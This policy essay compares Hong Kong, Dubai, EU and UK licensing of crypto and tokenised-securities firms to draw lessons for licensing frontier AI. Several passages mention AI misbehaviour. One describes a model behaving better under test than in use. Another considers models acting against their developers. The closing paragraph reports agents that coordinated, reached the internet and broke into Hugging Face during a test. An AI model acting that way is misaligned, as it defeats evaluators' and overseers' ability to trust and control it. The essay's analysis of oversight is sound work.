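2. The SFC judges the business, its owners and managers, and the assessor, and returns the application if it finds unresolved fundamental problems.
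3. Once the SFC accepts the application, the applicant builds and deploys its systems.
4. The applicant, the assessor and the SFC sign a three-way contract, and the assessor examines the design and the working systems together. The assessor must be an independent accounting firm.
5. If the SFC agrees with the report and nothing is outstanding, it grants the licence.

The SFC therefore still examines the dossier in stages. It dropped only the outsider's report on written plans, which it now reads itself. According to FX News Group's *HK regulator extends swift licensing process*, it made the change because direct contact with applicants during the inspections had worked well. The regulator previously had outsiders explain its expectations and apparently found that it could do this better in person, though that presumably takes more of its own staff's time.

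By June 2025, two years after the regime began, 32 platforms had applied (Legislative Council Secretariat, 2025). The SFC had licensed ten, was still considering nine and had sent one application back. The other twelve had withdrawn. Only about three of the ten licensees had started operating. Three of the world's leading exchanges were among those that withdrew, and the reported reasons were commercial: the cost of compliance, low turnover and the small range of tokens on offer.

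The filing dates in the SFC's *Lists of virtual asset trading platforms* give a rough idea of how early applicants left. By 28 August 2025 the SFC had recorded 17 departures (15 withdrawals and two returned applications) and no refusals. Half the departures came within twelve weeks of filing, and nearly all within six months. Applicants who expect to be refused seem to leave first, so a regulator's refusal rate is a poor measure of how strict it is.

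Seven of the withdrawals came in the last three weeks of May 2024, just before the transition period for existing platforms ended. That deadline probably explains many of them, though the early exits also fit the idea that staging saves applicants money. By May 2026, 13 platforms had licences and six applicants were still waiting, according to Blockhead's *Hong Kong Grants 13th Crypto Exchange Licence* (2026).

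### Dubai's four steps

Dubai's scheme was closer to a real pilot. Its regulator, the Virtual Assets Regulatory Authority (VARA), started work in March 2022 and approved its first firms that month, almost a year before it issued its main regulations. It called the early phase "minimum viable product" (MVP), a software term for the simplest version of a product worth giving to users. PwC (2023) described three MVP steps (a provisional permit, a preparatory licence and an operating licence), followed by a full-market licence.

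Firms with provisional approval could set up offices, get visas for staff and open bank accounts, but could not deal with customers, according to Pinsent Masons' *VARA's FMP licence rollout 'firm footing' for growth of UAE virtual assets*. VARA made an exception for BitOasis, a local exchange already operating. The preparatory licence gave a firm time to meet the conditions for opening. VARA granted Crypto.com one after reviewing its key staff, governance and money-laundering controls, according to VARA's *Crypto.com Secures MVP Preparatory License from Dubai's Virtual Assets Regulatory Authority* (2023).

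The operating licence was the first that normally let a firm take customers, and only some of them. Blockworks' *Binance one step away from full approval in Dubai with operational license* reported that individuals needed at least 500,000 dirhams, about $136,000, in liquid capital. Binance, the largest exchange in the world, went through all four steps:

| Step | Whom the firm may serve | When Binance reached it |
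|---|---|---|
| Provisional approval | Nobody | March 2022 |
| Preparatory licence | Nobody | September 2022 |
| Operating licence | Institutions and qualified individuals | July 2023 |
| Full licence | Ordinary retail customers as well | April 2024 |

The labels confused people here too. VARA's September 2022 announcement, *Binance Secures MVP Licence from Dubai's Virtual Assets Regulatory Authority*, described a licence that allowed Binance to offer exchange and custody services to qualified customers. Blockworks later called the same licence preparatory, and Fortune (2023) reported that Binance did not become the first firm approved for exchange services until July 2023.

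VARA has since reduced the four steps to two for new firms. A firm first applies for an initial approval by submitting a business plan and details of its owners and senior managers, and typically pays half the application fee, according to VARA's *License Applications*. The approval lets it rent an office and hire staff, but not do any crypto business. The firm then applies for the full licence, which requires more documents and sometimes interviews. VARA can attach conditions to that licence, such as a restriction to wealthier customers, so it can still impose the old operating stage as a condition.

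Both regulators thus simplified their processes to an inexpensive early look at the people and the plans, followed by one thorough examination of the firm those people have built.

### A safety case as the dossier

An argument for staging AI licences in the same way needs three premises:

- Evidence about a developer also comes in parts. These are its security, its procedures, the results of its evaluations and its record of incidents.
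- The early parts predict the later ones, so an authority can turn weak developers away early without making many mistakes.
- The model does not change while the authority works through the parts.

The natural dossier for a frontier model is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades. For a model, the main claim might be that giving the public access to it will not materially help anyone build a biological weapon. Narrower claims would support this one, for example that the model's safeguards stop people who ask for such help and that thieves cannot copy the weights and remove the safeguards.

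The evidence for these claims becomes available at different times. Security and written procedures exist before training starts, while evaluations need a model to test. The incident record comes from earlier models, or from the new one after its release. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposes a reporting calendar along these lines. Developers of the most dangerous models would notify the regulator before training and submit to checkpoints halfway through. All covered developers would report test results and safeguards before release, and misuse and newly found weaknesses afterwards. Ayobami suggests requiring a licence before release as one way to enforce this.

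A Vietnamese exchange passes the first stage of review before it has to prove its capital. For staging to save an AI developer much money, the first stage has to come before training, because the training run is often the developer's largest single expense. If review starts only when the model is ready for release, the developer has already spent that money, and officials have to decide on a finished product that its owner badly needs to sell.

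A first stage before training would also help with the evidence, because the developer could file its argument before it had results, stating which tests it would run, what would count as a pass and what it would do after a fail. The authority would judge the reasoning before either side knew which answer that reasoning would favour. This is the closest equivalent of Hong Kong's report on design.

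This only works if the pass mark is precise. Ayobami criticises Meta's safety framework for using phrases such as "significant uplift", which let the developer decide afterwards what was significant. Ayobami proposes that regulators instead define each risk level by concrete tasks. For example, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic would be at the third of four levels. But a new model may be dangerous in a way that the list of tasks doesn't cover. The authority would therefore have to keep the right to add tests later, and the more it used that right, the less the developer could rely on having passed the first stage.

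### How well early evidence predicts later evidence

The evidence from exchanges is not encouraging. Under VARA's programme, BitOasis received provisional approval in March 2022 and a conditional operating licence in April 2023. VARA's *BitOasis becomes the first Broker-Dealer to secure MVP Operational Licence* (2023) described the licence as the final step of the MVP process. BitOasis did not meet the remaining conditions within the 30 to 60 days allowed, and VARA (2023) suspended the licence in July. Until VARA (2024) lifted the suspension the following April, BitOasis could only wind down positions and process withdrawals. VARA had also admitted FTX to the programme a few months before the exchange collapsed.

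Hong Kong's experience was similar, if less dramatic. An outside assessor first examined the designs of the four platforms that the SFC licensed in December 2024, but inspectors still found problems that the platforms had to correct. These cases are few and include only firms that got through the early stages. Nobody knows how the rejected or discouraged applicants would have done, so the early checks may have kept out much worse firms.

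An authority would probably learn even less from an AI developer passing an early stage. Good security and careful procedures make it more likely that a company will handle a dangerous model properly, but they do not predict which abilities will appear in training. A written procedure is also weak evidence of what a company does under pressure. Ayobami gives the example of Google, which had committed to reporting its models' capabilities publicly and then released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the accompanying document. ARI found that all three leading developers had walked back or worked around voluntary commitments, which suggests that this was not a single lapse.

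The incident record is probably the most useful of the early parts, since it shows how a developer behaved when something went wrong. But a new developer has no record, and a developer that reports honestly may look worse than one that hides its incidents. Until reporting is compulsory and somebody checks it, an authority that gave the record much weight would reward developers for not reporting incidents.

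An early stage can still be useful for screening out applications. If a developer cannot keep its model's weights from being stolen, an authority has good reason to end the examination there, whatever the model's test results might be. Passing the stage should count for much less, and in particular should not shorten the testing of the model.

### Review times and model generations

The premise that the model stays the same is the hardest to defend, because staged reviews have taken so long. The four Hong Kong platforms licensed in December 2024 had applied under transitional arrangements. The SFC's *Other useful materials* lists a notice of 1 March 2024 that the application period had ended, so even these relatively quick cases took at least nine and a half months. NewBX, the 13th licensee, waited almost three times as long.

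| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| US review of a covered frontier model | Up to 30 days |
| Hong Kong, the four platforms licensed in December 2024 | At least 9½ months from application |
| **OpenAI, from GPT-5 to the first release of GPT-5.6** | **10½ months** |
| Vietnam, longest lawful route without repeated filings | 13½ months |
| Dubai, Binance from provisional approval to full licence | 25 months |
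| Hong Kong, NewBX | Almost 28 months from application |

OpenAI released several intermediate versions between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable about two months after announcing Mythos. A review as long as Binance's would have lasted through several generations of models, and the authority would have ended up licensing a model that hardly anybody still used.

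The comparison is a little unfair to the financial regulators, because applicants spent much of the time building systems, raising money or correcting faults, and a finished model needs less of that work. The steps also varied in length. Going by the dates in VARA's *News & Announcements*, Binance took six months to get from provisional approval to its next licence, Crypto.com took nine, and Komainu, which stores tokens for institutions, took four. Even four months is a long time to hold back a model when competitors are releasing theirs.

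An authority could keep the slow and fast parts of its review in separate files. It could examine the developer's security, procedures and management once a year, or after a serious incident, and use that file for every model the company makes. The file on each new model would then contain only the test results and the part of the safety case that depends on them. Thirty days might be enough to review that file if the authority and the developer had already agreed on the tests, but would almost certainly be too short if the authority were dealing with the developer for the first time.

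Changes to the model during those 30 days are easier to detect than changes to an exchange. The developer can file a hash of the weights, a short code computed from the whole file that changes if any number in the file does. Officials can then confirm that the released model is the one they reviewed. The hash doesn't cover additions around the weights, such as new tools or instructions, which can make an unchanged model considerably more dangerous. The safety case helps identify what to review again after such additions. If a developer lets its model run code, the claims about what the model can do need new evidence, but the claims about theft of the weights may not.

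### Licences for training, compute and applications

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, divides the process by activity. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences:

- A **training licence** for any developer that wants to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. The applicant must present detailed plans for reducing risk, including how it would shut down a system whose risks were unacceptable.
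- A **compute licence** for cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second. They must track their hardware and know who their customers are.
- An **application licence** for developers who build on a licensed model. Approval is automatic if the application does not significantly increase the model's capabilities.

Three different companies may hold the three licences, so this is not one staged dossier. But the training licence comes before the largest expense, which is where a first stage saves the most. The compute licence adds a check that no exchange regulator has had in quite this form. If a developer trained a larger model than it had declared, its data centre would have a record of the work. The threshold for data centres is also low enough to cover facilities well before they become important, since a centre running at exactly 10¹⁷ operations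 per second would need a little over three years to reach the training threshold.

The weak point is the gap between training and use. When the regulator grants the training licence, the model does not exist, so the regulator can judge only plans. It then grants the application licence on the assumption that somebody has approved the model. ControlAI does not describe a separate licence based on the finished model's test results, although Hong Kong makes its final decision at that stage. ControlAI does propose that nobody may develop or deploy a system without a safety case, meaning a robust argument that the AI won't use the capabilities of concern. The regulator could supply the missing stage by examining that safety case after training and before release.

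ControlAI also wants to ban some systems outright, including any that surpass human intelligence in general tasks and any that improve other AI systems, so developers could not get a licence for them even with a staged dossier.

The automatic approvals are meant to deal with the speed of change, and they would spare the regulator from reviewing thousands of harmless products. But it is hard to decide which products qualify. A developer often cannot tell whether a new tool or extra training has significantly raised a model's capabilities without running much the same evaluations that a full review would require. Automatic approval would therefore save more time for the regulator than for the developer, and the developer would judge whether its own product needed a review.

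## Limits on size that rise as evidence comes in

With a staged dossier, the product stays off the market until the applicant passes the last stage. An authority can instead let a firm open early under an exposure limit, a cap on customers, value or users that bounds the harm if the firm fails. The authority can then raise the cap as the firm proves itself.

A fixed cap stays the same throughout the pilot, while a gated cap rises at set points if the firm produces the evidence the authority has asked for. Both limit harm while they apply, but a fixed cap gives a well-run firm no way to earn a higher limit. Vietnam has neither, because its Resolution restricts who may trade but not how much. The EU and the UK have both capped a related market, the EU with fixed caps and the UK with gated ones.

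That market is tokenised securities, meaning shares, bonds and fund units that investors trade as tokens on a distributed ledger, a transaction record that several computers share and keep in sync.

### The EU's fixed caps

Ordinary EU law expects investors to trade through a bank or broker. It also gives a central role in settlement, the step where the security and the payment change hands, to a central securities depository, which keeps the official record of who owns what. A shared ledger can do much of this work in one place, so the ordinary rules get in its way. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/858* (2022), better known as the DLT Pilot Regime, national regulators have been able to waive some of those rules since 23 March 2023. With the right waivers, a platform may:

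- admit members of the public directly, if they understand the technology and accept its risks
- record ownership on the ledger instead of in conventional securities accounts
- take payment in commercial bank money or e-money tokens instead of central bank money, the balances that banks hold at the central bank
- depart from some rules on failed settlements, outsourcing and the reporting of trades

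The operator requests each waiver separately, shows that the technology justifies it and offers substitute protections. The Frankfurt platform 21X, for example, may admit retail investors without a broker, but it must test their knowledge and talk to the German regulator every month. Firms outside the scheme can still handle tokenised securities under the ordinary law, so it is closer to a sandbox than to a pilot licence, despite its name.

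A platform may admit shares only if the company is worth less than €500 million, bonds only if the issue is less than €1 billion, and fund units only if the fund has less than €500 million under management. It must refuse any new security that would bring the total value on the platform to €6 billion. Rising prices can still push the total higher, and at €9 billion the operator must start winding down. National regulators may lower these limits for a particular platform but may not raise them under the Regulation. Each permission lasts at most six years.

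The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, reviewed the scheme in June 2025. ESMA (2025) counted three authorised operators as of 31 May, more than two years after the start. CSD Prague had recorded six share issues worth about €11.9 million and one debt issue worth €401. 21X had one debt issue of up to $500 million, and 360X had not opened. CSD Prague was using about 0.2% of its €6 billion ceiling, and 21X was using less than a tenth of its ceiling.

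### Whether the caps kept firms away

Nobody had come near the caps, but a cap can deter firms that would have reached it, and those firms never appear in the data. According to ESMA, several potential applicants named the limits as their main reason for staying out, and the caps on individual securities shut out most large issuers. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reported that three national regulators had also called for reform, and that critics complained most about the narrow scope and low limits.

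Whether a capped platform could make money depends on its fees. In a hypothetical example, a platform that earns 0.01% a year on the securities it holds would take in €600,000 at the €6 billion ceiling, which would hardly pay the staff of a regulated securities business. At 0.1%, it would take in €6 million and might do well. The evidence does not show which case is more typical. ESMA made no formal impact assessment and acknowledged that it had little data.

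There are several other explanations for the low uptake:

- Platforms could not settle in central bank money, so large investors had to accept some risk that a private issuer of money would fail.
- They had no live links to the conventional depositories and payment systems, which left their securities isolated.
- Building a platform cost a lot, especially for firms new to EU financial law.
- The six-year limit made it risky to invest in a business that might have to close.
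- Most tokenised securities on the market were structured products, whose returns depend on some other asset, and the pilot excluded them, according to Taylor Wessing (2026). National laws on issuing tokens also differed or conflicted.

The history of 360X supports these explanations. It suspended its application because it could not find a ledger-based settlement system that met the rules, not because of the caps. While it waited, it got permission to run a conventional trading venue. It resumed the application in December 2024 after finding a solution, and by April 2025 the application had been approved without 360X requesting any waivers.

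Inspired by the UK's scheme, ESMA recommended higher limits that regulators could adjust to each platform's risks. It also wanted to drop the six-year term and give successful platforms a route into permanent regulation. Under the existing rules, a platform that outgrew its limits had to wind down.

The European Commission went further on size in December 2025, when it proposed a package of financial legislation that would amend the pilot. According to its *Questions and answers on the market integration package*, the changes would abolish the caps on individual securities, admit structured products, remove the time limit and raise the ceiling for each platform from €6 billion to €100 billion. Settlement platforms with less than €10 billion would get lighter rules. Taylor Wessing expects a political agreement by the end of 2027.

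So the ceiling would rise nearly seventeenfold although no platform had tested the old one. The main evidence behind the increase is that few firms joined the pilot, which is weak evidence that larger platforms would be safe. The proposal also relies mostly on others to provide the missing links to central banks. One of those links may improve sooner, since the European Central Bank plans to conditionally accept securities on licensed ledger platforms as collateral from June 2027, according to Cryptured's *ECB sets June 2027 plan for DLT collateral expansion* (2026).

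### The UK's four gates

The UK opened its Digital Securities Sandbox in September 2024, under two regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The Bank of England's *Guidance on the operation of the Digital Securities Sandbox* (2024) sets out four gates:

| Gate | What the firm has to show | What it may do afterwards | Firms there in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
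| 1 | It is a UK company with a suitable business, a clean record and, usually, a legal obstacle to its plans outside the sandbox | Test its systems, with no live business | 15 |
| 2 | Sound governance, cyber defences, a plan for winding down and money for at least six months' costs | Handle real securities within starting limits | 3 |
| 3 | Higher standards of governance and risk management | Handle more, under higher limits | None |
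| 4 | That it meets all the rules of a new permanent regime | Operate without sandbox limits | None |

The Rupture Brief's *Bank of England and FCA Promise a Permanent Tokenized-Securities Regime by Mid-2028* (2026) reports that 18 firms are in the Digital Securities Sandbox, three of them cleared for live activity. The Bank of England's *Digital Securities Sandbox Dashboard* lists approvals only for Gates 1 and 2. Gate 4 has to wait for a permanent regime, which should take effect in 2029.

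Eight firms were in the sandbox in April 2025 (MLex, *Eight firms approved for UK digital securities sandbox*, 2025). HSBC was the first to pass Gate 2, on 13 July 2026 (Ledger Insights, *Capital markets News*). The London Stock Exchange Group was second (Disrupts, *LSEG Digital Securities Depositary clears UK sandbox Gate 2*). ClearToken was third and is allowed to issue and settle tokenised versions of existing securities (Asset Servicing Times, *ClearToken receives BoE approval for digital securities depository*).

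The Bank set each firm's starting limits by type of security. A firm may hold £600 million of UK government bonds, £900 million of sterling corporate bonds, £1.8 billion of corporate bonds in other currencies, £600 million of asset-backed securities and £300 million of short-term debt. That adds up to £4.2 billion, less than the EU's ceiling of €6 billion.

A firm can raise its limit in two ways. After Gate 2, it can ask for up to about twice its starting limit in the main bond categories by showing that it has enough business to use the higher limit, without meeting any higher standard. To go beyond that, it has to pass Gate 3. The Bank also caps the total for the whole sandbox in the main types of security, so a firm's allowance depends partly on how much the others are using. The EU's pilot had no such overall cap, so ten platforms could together have held ten times the limit for one.

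Low limits let the Bank examine firms less closely. At Gate 2, firms attest to their own compliance with the rules, and supervisors concentrate on four dangers: a breach of the limits, a cyberattack that spreads to other institutions, a large loss of assets, and a disorderly closure. The Bank aims to decide within four months. If it is wrong about a firm, the limits are supposed to contain the damage. Members of the public can't hold securities in their own names, without a custodian, until the firm has passed Gate 3.

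Progress through the gates has been slow. The Bank expected to hold its first Gate 3 review 15 to 18 months after the start, between December 2025 and March 2026, but no firm had live business to review by then. The FCA's *Digital Securities Sandbox (DSS)* gives March 2027 as the approximate end of applications and December 2028 as the sandbox's closing date. EconoTimes' *UK Launches Project Athena, Seeks Digital Securities Sandbox Extension to 2032* (2026) reports that the regulators now want to extend the sandbox until January 2032, which needs Parliament's approval.

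At 26 months old, the EU pilot had authorised three operators and the UK sandbox had cleared three firms for live business, so the UK's caps, which could rise, did not get firms to market any faster. The UK may have attracted more interest, with 15 other firms in testing, but the EU had about ten more in the pipeline, and passing Gate 1 takes little effort. Both markets lacked settlement in central bank money on a ledger, and the Bank doesn't expect to offer a live link until 2028. The caps probably did discourage some large institutions in the EU, but the UK's slow start suggests that they were not the main cause of the slow start in the EU.

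Commercial pressure can loosen a cap before evidence comes in. In June 2026 the Bank of England dropped its plan to limit how much each household or firm could hold of a stablecoin, a token meant to keep the value of a currency, and set a temporary cap of £40 billion on each coin instead. It had not yet seen how the coins behaved under the stricter limit. The changes were partly meant to make sterling coins more commercially viable, according to Bloomberg's *BOE Sets £40 Billion Stablecoin Cap and Drops Holding Limit* (2026). A cap on AI users could easily be loosened in the same way, because the developer can measure the revenue it is losing but nobody can measure the disasters the cap prevents.

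### Trusted partners

AI developers already limit exposure when they give a new model only to trusted partners. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations and asked them to use it to secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. If the trend holds, the partners had roughly seven months to repair their systems before other models caught up.

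The Bank starts a firm small because the firm might fail, whereas Anthropic chose its partners because of who they were, and its restriction would have served much of its purpose even if the model had worked perfectly. Anthropic did not say in advance what evidence from the partners would lead it to release the model to everyone, and neither did the government say what evidence it needed when it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for twelve days. In June Anthropic released Fable, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, so the wider release depended at least partly on a change to the product.

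Selected partners are also a poor sample of the general public. A hospital or bank that uses a model to find security holes in its own network can report bugs and mistakes, but it will rarely try to misuse the model, so the authority would learn little about what the public would attempt.

### The arithmetic of a cap

A hypothetical exchange is capped at 1,000 customers, who may each deposit up to $5,000. If it collapses and every deposit disappears, its customers lose at most $5 million. The authority can set that maximum in advance by choosing the cap.

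Now suppose that every user of an AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster with it, independently of the others. The chance that a given user causes no disaster is 0.999999. The chance that *n* users all cause none is 0.999999 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − 0.999999ⁿ

| Customers or users | Most that the exchange's customers can lose | Chance of a disaster with the model |
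|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $5 million | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | $500 million | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | $5 billion | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | $50 billion | Over 99.9% |

The cap limits the size of the exchange's loss, but for the model it limits only the probability of a disaster.

If vetting made partners a hundred times less likely to cause a disaster, the chance of one with 1,000 partners would fall to 0.001%. But a limit on the number of organisations can still allow many users. If a hundred partners each gave the model to 1,000 employees, and each employee carried the original risk, the chance of a disaster would be 9.5%.

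Small releases also produce little direct evidence about rare disasters. If 1,000 people use the model and no disaster occurs, an authority can be 95% confident only that the chance per user is below about 0.3%, which is 3,000 times the rate in the example. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million users without a disaster. If the true rate were one in a million, the chance of at least one disaster among those users would be 95%.

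Because AI disasters are rare, decisions to raise limits on AI would have to depend on less serious events that happen often enough to count. An authority could measure how many users got around the safeguards, how serious their requests were, and how long the developer took to notice and shut them out. It would also have to assume that these events help predict disasters, which is plausible for misuse but hard to check. A trading platform is easier to judge because a failed settlement or a breached limit is itself one of the failures the regulator worries about.

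The authority must also be able to lower a cap. The Bank of England can tighten a firm's limits or withdraw its approval, and every firm must keep a plan for closing in an orderly way. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can likewise cut users off. Once it publishes the weights, the authority can no longer adjust the cap, so publication would have to require separate approval under a much stricter standard.

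### Risks that do not depend on the number of customers

The Bank of England acknowledges in its guidance that the risk of a cyberattack spreading from a firm "may not be mitigated by limits", because that risk depends on the defences of the firm and its participants rather than on how much business they do.

Similarly, limiting the number of customers does not make theft of an AI model less likely. The chance that someone steals the weights depends on the developer's security and on how badly thieves want them, and news that a model is too dangerous for general release may even attract attempts. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards and give it to anyone, regardless of the cap.

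The cap also doesn't cover the developer's own use of the model. Before Gate 2, a British firm can only test its platform without real securities, so a limit of zero means customers have nothing at risk. But an AI model already has all its abilities during testing, and the developer's employees can put it to real work before any customer sees it, perhaps with fewer safeguards. A long restricted release would extend the period in which only the developer and a few partners have those abilities.

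Suppose theft and internal use together add a 0.5% chance of disaster (another invented figure) however many customers there are. Cutting the number of customers from a million to 1,000 would then reduce the total risk from 63% to 0.6%, but cutting it again to 100 would reduce it only to 0.51%. Almost all of the remaining risk would come from theft and internal use, which better security and monitoring would reduce more than a stricter cap would.

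The risk that a model acts on its own, against the wishes of its developer and its user, depends on how many copies are running, for how long, and what they can reach. Each customer may run thousands of copies at once. A hundred partners with 10,000 copies each would run a million, and if each copy had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would again be 63%. To limit this risk, an authority would have to cap the number of copies or the computing power behind them, restrict which networks and accounts they could use, and apply the same limits to the copies the developer runs for itself.

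## Review shared among several agencies

Someone has to judge whether an applicant has earned the next stage or a higher limit. For frontier AI, no single agency knows enough to do that alone. Experts on hacking tend to work for intelligence agencies and experts on pathogens for health and defence departments, while the officials who know how to run a licensing scheme are often financial regulators. Joint review, in which several agencies examine one application, is a common answer in finance. It takes four forms:

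- **Lead agency.** One agency runs the process and must consult the others, as Vietnam's finance ministry does with the police ministry and the central bank.
- **Vetoes.** Every agency must agree. In the UK's Digital Securities Sandbox, the Bank of England oversees settlement and the Financial Conduct Authority oversees trading, so a firm that wants to do both on one ledger needs a yes from each.
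- **Shared file.** Each agency makes its own decision, but all of them can read the same documents and examination reports. American states do this for companies that move customers' money, including many crypto exchanges.
- **Recognition.** One agency decides and the others must accept the result. The EU licenses crypto firms this way.

Real schemes often combine these forms. Vietnam's police ministry formally has only a consultative role, but it holds something close to a veto because no application is complete without its appraisal of the security file.

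### How the agencies' mistakes combine

Suppose that each of three agencies rejects a good applicant 10% of the time and passes a bad one 30% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. If all three must agree, a good applicant succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, so the agencies turn away 27% of the good ones. A bad applicant succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Other rules give very different results:

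| Rule | Good applicants refused | Bad applicants licensed |
|---|---|---|
| One agency decides | 10% | 30% |
| All three must agree, with independent mistakes | 27% | 2.7% |
| All three must agree, but they always make the same mistakes | 10% | 30% |
| Two of the three must agree, with independent mistakes | 2.8% | 22% |
| Any one can license for all, and the applicant may try each in turn | 0.1% | 66% |

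This calculation depends most on the agencies making independent errors, which they don't when they read the same dossier. Suppose a bad applicant's documents are good enough to fool all three agencies 20% of the time. Otherwise, each agency independently misses the problem 12.5% of the time, so its overall miss rate is still 30%. The three together then license about 20% of bad applicants, more than seven times as many as in the independent case.

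Dividing the work by speciality has a similar effect. If a model's only fault is that it helps hackers, and only one of the three agencies can recognise this, that agency misses it 30% of the time. The other two stop the model only by mistake, which each does 10% of the time, so the chance that it passes is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 24%. Specialists are still necessary, because an agency that knows nothing about viruses cannot assess a biological risk. But three specialists provide only one check on each danger, and good applicants still have to get past all three.

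AI developers write most of the documents that agencies would review, and a model that behaves better under test than in use could mislead every agency that ran the same test. An extra agency therefore adds little unless it brings its own tests or its own access to the model. Reviewing at the same time is faster, since three 30-day reviews take 30 days instead of 90, but the agencies can't learn from each other's findings until the end.

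### Malta and the European passport

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has required crypto firms to get a licence since 30 December 2024, with a transition period for firms already in business. A firm applies to the regulator of one member state and can then use the licence as a "passport" to operate in all 27. The national regulator therefore acts as gatekeeper for the whole single market, as Hogan Lovells' *MICA CASP authorisations* points out.

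Malta was the fastest to issue licences. It licensed OKX and Crypto.com on 27 January 2025, four weeks after the rules took effect, according to CoinGeek's *EU regulatory review criticizes Malta MiCA licensing process*. It went on to issue five licences, behind only Germany with 12 and the Netherlands with 11. In April the board of ESMA, the EU markets regulator, ordered a peer review of how the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA) had licensed a firm that ESMA did not name. In a peer review, a committee set up by ESMA assesses a national regulator's work against common standards.

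The committee published its findings in July. According to BusinessNow.mt, it found that the MFSA fully met expectations for staff and resources, largely met them in supervising firms after licensing, and only partially met them in granting the licence. The MFSA had approved the firm without resolving problems with its business plan, conflicts of interest, governance, computer systems and controls on money laundering. The committee thought the MFSA should have taken more time and had the firm fix these problems first.

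Lack of expertise does not explain this. The MFSA had grown from 230 staff in 2018 to 550, and in an earlier clean-up it had licensed only 13 of more than 180 registered crypto companies. Some of its speed may even come from having licensed crypto firms for years under its previous regime. MFSA (2025) welcomed the review and stressed its overall finding that the authority was largely meeting expectations.

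Incentives are a more likely explanation. A small country gets the jobs and fees from an exchange, while most of its customers live elsewhere and would bear most of the losses. Christopher Buttigieg, head of supervision at the MFSA, Malta's financial regulator, told BusinessNow.mt that carrying out the recommendations would make Malta stronger "both in attracting companies and in carrying out day-to-day supervision". But the review covered only one licence, so it can't establish that Malta was laxer than its neighbours.

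ESMA also used the case to advise all national regulators to assess how fast a firm expects to grow, and to review the systems that hold customers' tokens before granting a licence, according to A&O Shearman's *ESMA peer review report issuing CASP oversight recommendations under MiCAR* (2025). The MFSA, which had already licensed the firm, set itself a deadline of the end of September to carry out the recommendations it had received.

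The dispute had spread by 15 September, when the French, Italian and Austrian regulators called for ESMA to supervise the major crypto firms directly. Marie-Anne Barbat-Layani, the head of France's regulator, said that platforms were shopping around Europe for "a weak link", according to Reuters' *France threatens to block crypto licence 'passporting' in EU regulatory fight* (2025). She said France might refuse to honour another state's licence, though she called this an "atomic weapon" and admitted it was legally complex. None of the three regulators gave an example of a rule that another state had misread, which makes the charge hard to check.

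Their joint statement, FMA's *French, Austrian and Italian markets authorities call for a stronger European framework*, also proposed that every firm undergo an independent cybersecurity audit before it is licensed and periodically afterwards. This would address the weakness found in Malta without transferring any powers, because every national regulator would get evidence from someone other than the applicant.

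On 4 December 2025 the European Commission proposed transferring the supervision of crypto firms from national regulators to ESMA (Arendt's *Market Integration Package*). A Council of the EU paper confirms that the proposal covers all crypto firms, and the European Central Bank backed it, according to CoinGeek. France repeated its threat in 2026, PYMNTS reported.

Finance ministers agreed on a much weaker version on 9 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Savings and investments union*, 2026). ESMA would supervise an estimated ten to fifteen crypto firms, and the national regulators on its Board of Supervisors could together pause most of its decisions, according to Mulder (2026) in *EU Friday*, a critical newsletter by a Brussels consultancy. The European Parliament still has to negotiate, so fifteen months after the Malta review the passport works as it did before.

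For AI, the EU avoided this problem by having the Commission supervise the developers of general-purpose models. The problem could return between countries if, as Google has proposed, each country eventually tests its own companies' models and accepts the others' approvals. An American agency would decide for Europe whether an American model was safe, and the United States would have a stronger commercial interest in the model than Malta ever had in an exchange. The last row of the table would not quite apply, because a developer can't easily change its nationality to find a more lenient regulator. But the importing countries would depend on one agency's judgement, so they would need at least the right to see the evidence and to suspend recognition quickly.

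### Shared files, from payments to AI

In the United States, crypto exchanges usually need a state licence as a money transmitter, a business that moves customers' money. A firm that wants to serve the whole country needs nearly fifty of these licences. The states have reduced the duplication by using a common online platform, the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System (NMLS), which opened in 2008 for mortgage lenders. Under a later agreement among many states, one state reviews the parts of an application that all of them require, such as the business plan and the owners' backgrounds. The others rely on that review and check only their own extra requirements. States also send joint teams to examine the largest payments companies, so that one examination serves many states.

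Each state can still refuse the licence, so a firm can't gain entry to the whole country through the most lenient state. But if forty states rely on one state's background check, the firm's background is checked only once. Relying on one examiner saves the most work and does the least harm on facts that any competent examiner would establish in the same way, such as whether an owner has a criminal record.

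Something similar may be possible for AI. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services to run it (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A portal for developers opened in November, and companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register by 1 January. They must also report safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). New York and California require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and share a definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer can therefore write one set of documents for both states.

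Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that New York share the confidential reports it receives with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators, most obviously NMLS, which New York's financial regulator already uses. Narayan is concerned mainly with models that companies use internally. In July, OpenAI agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model, took a cybersecurity test with some safeguards switched off. They found a way to communicate with each other, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

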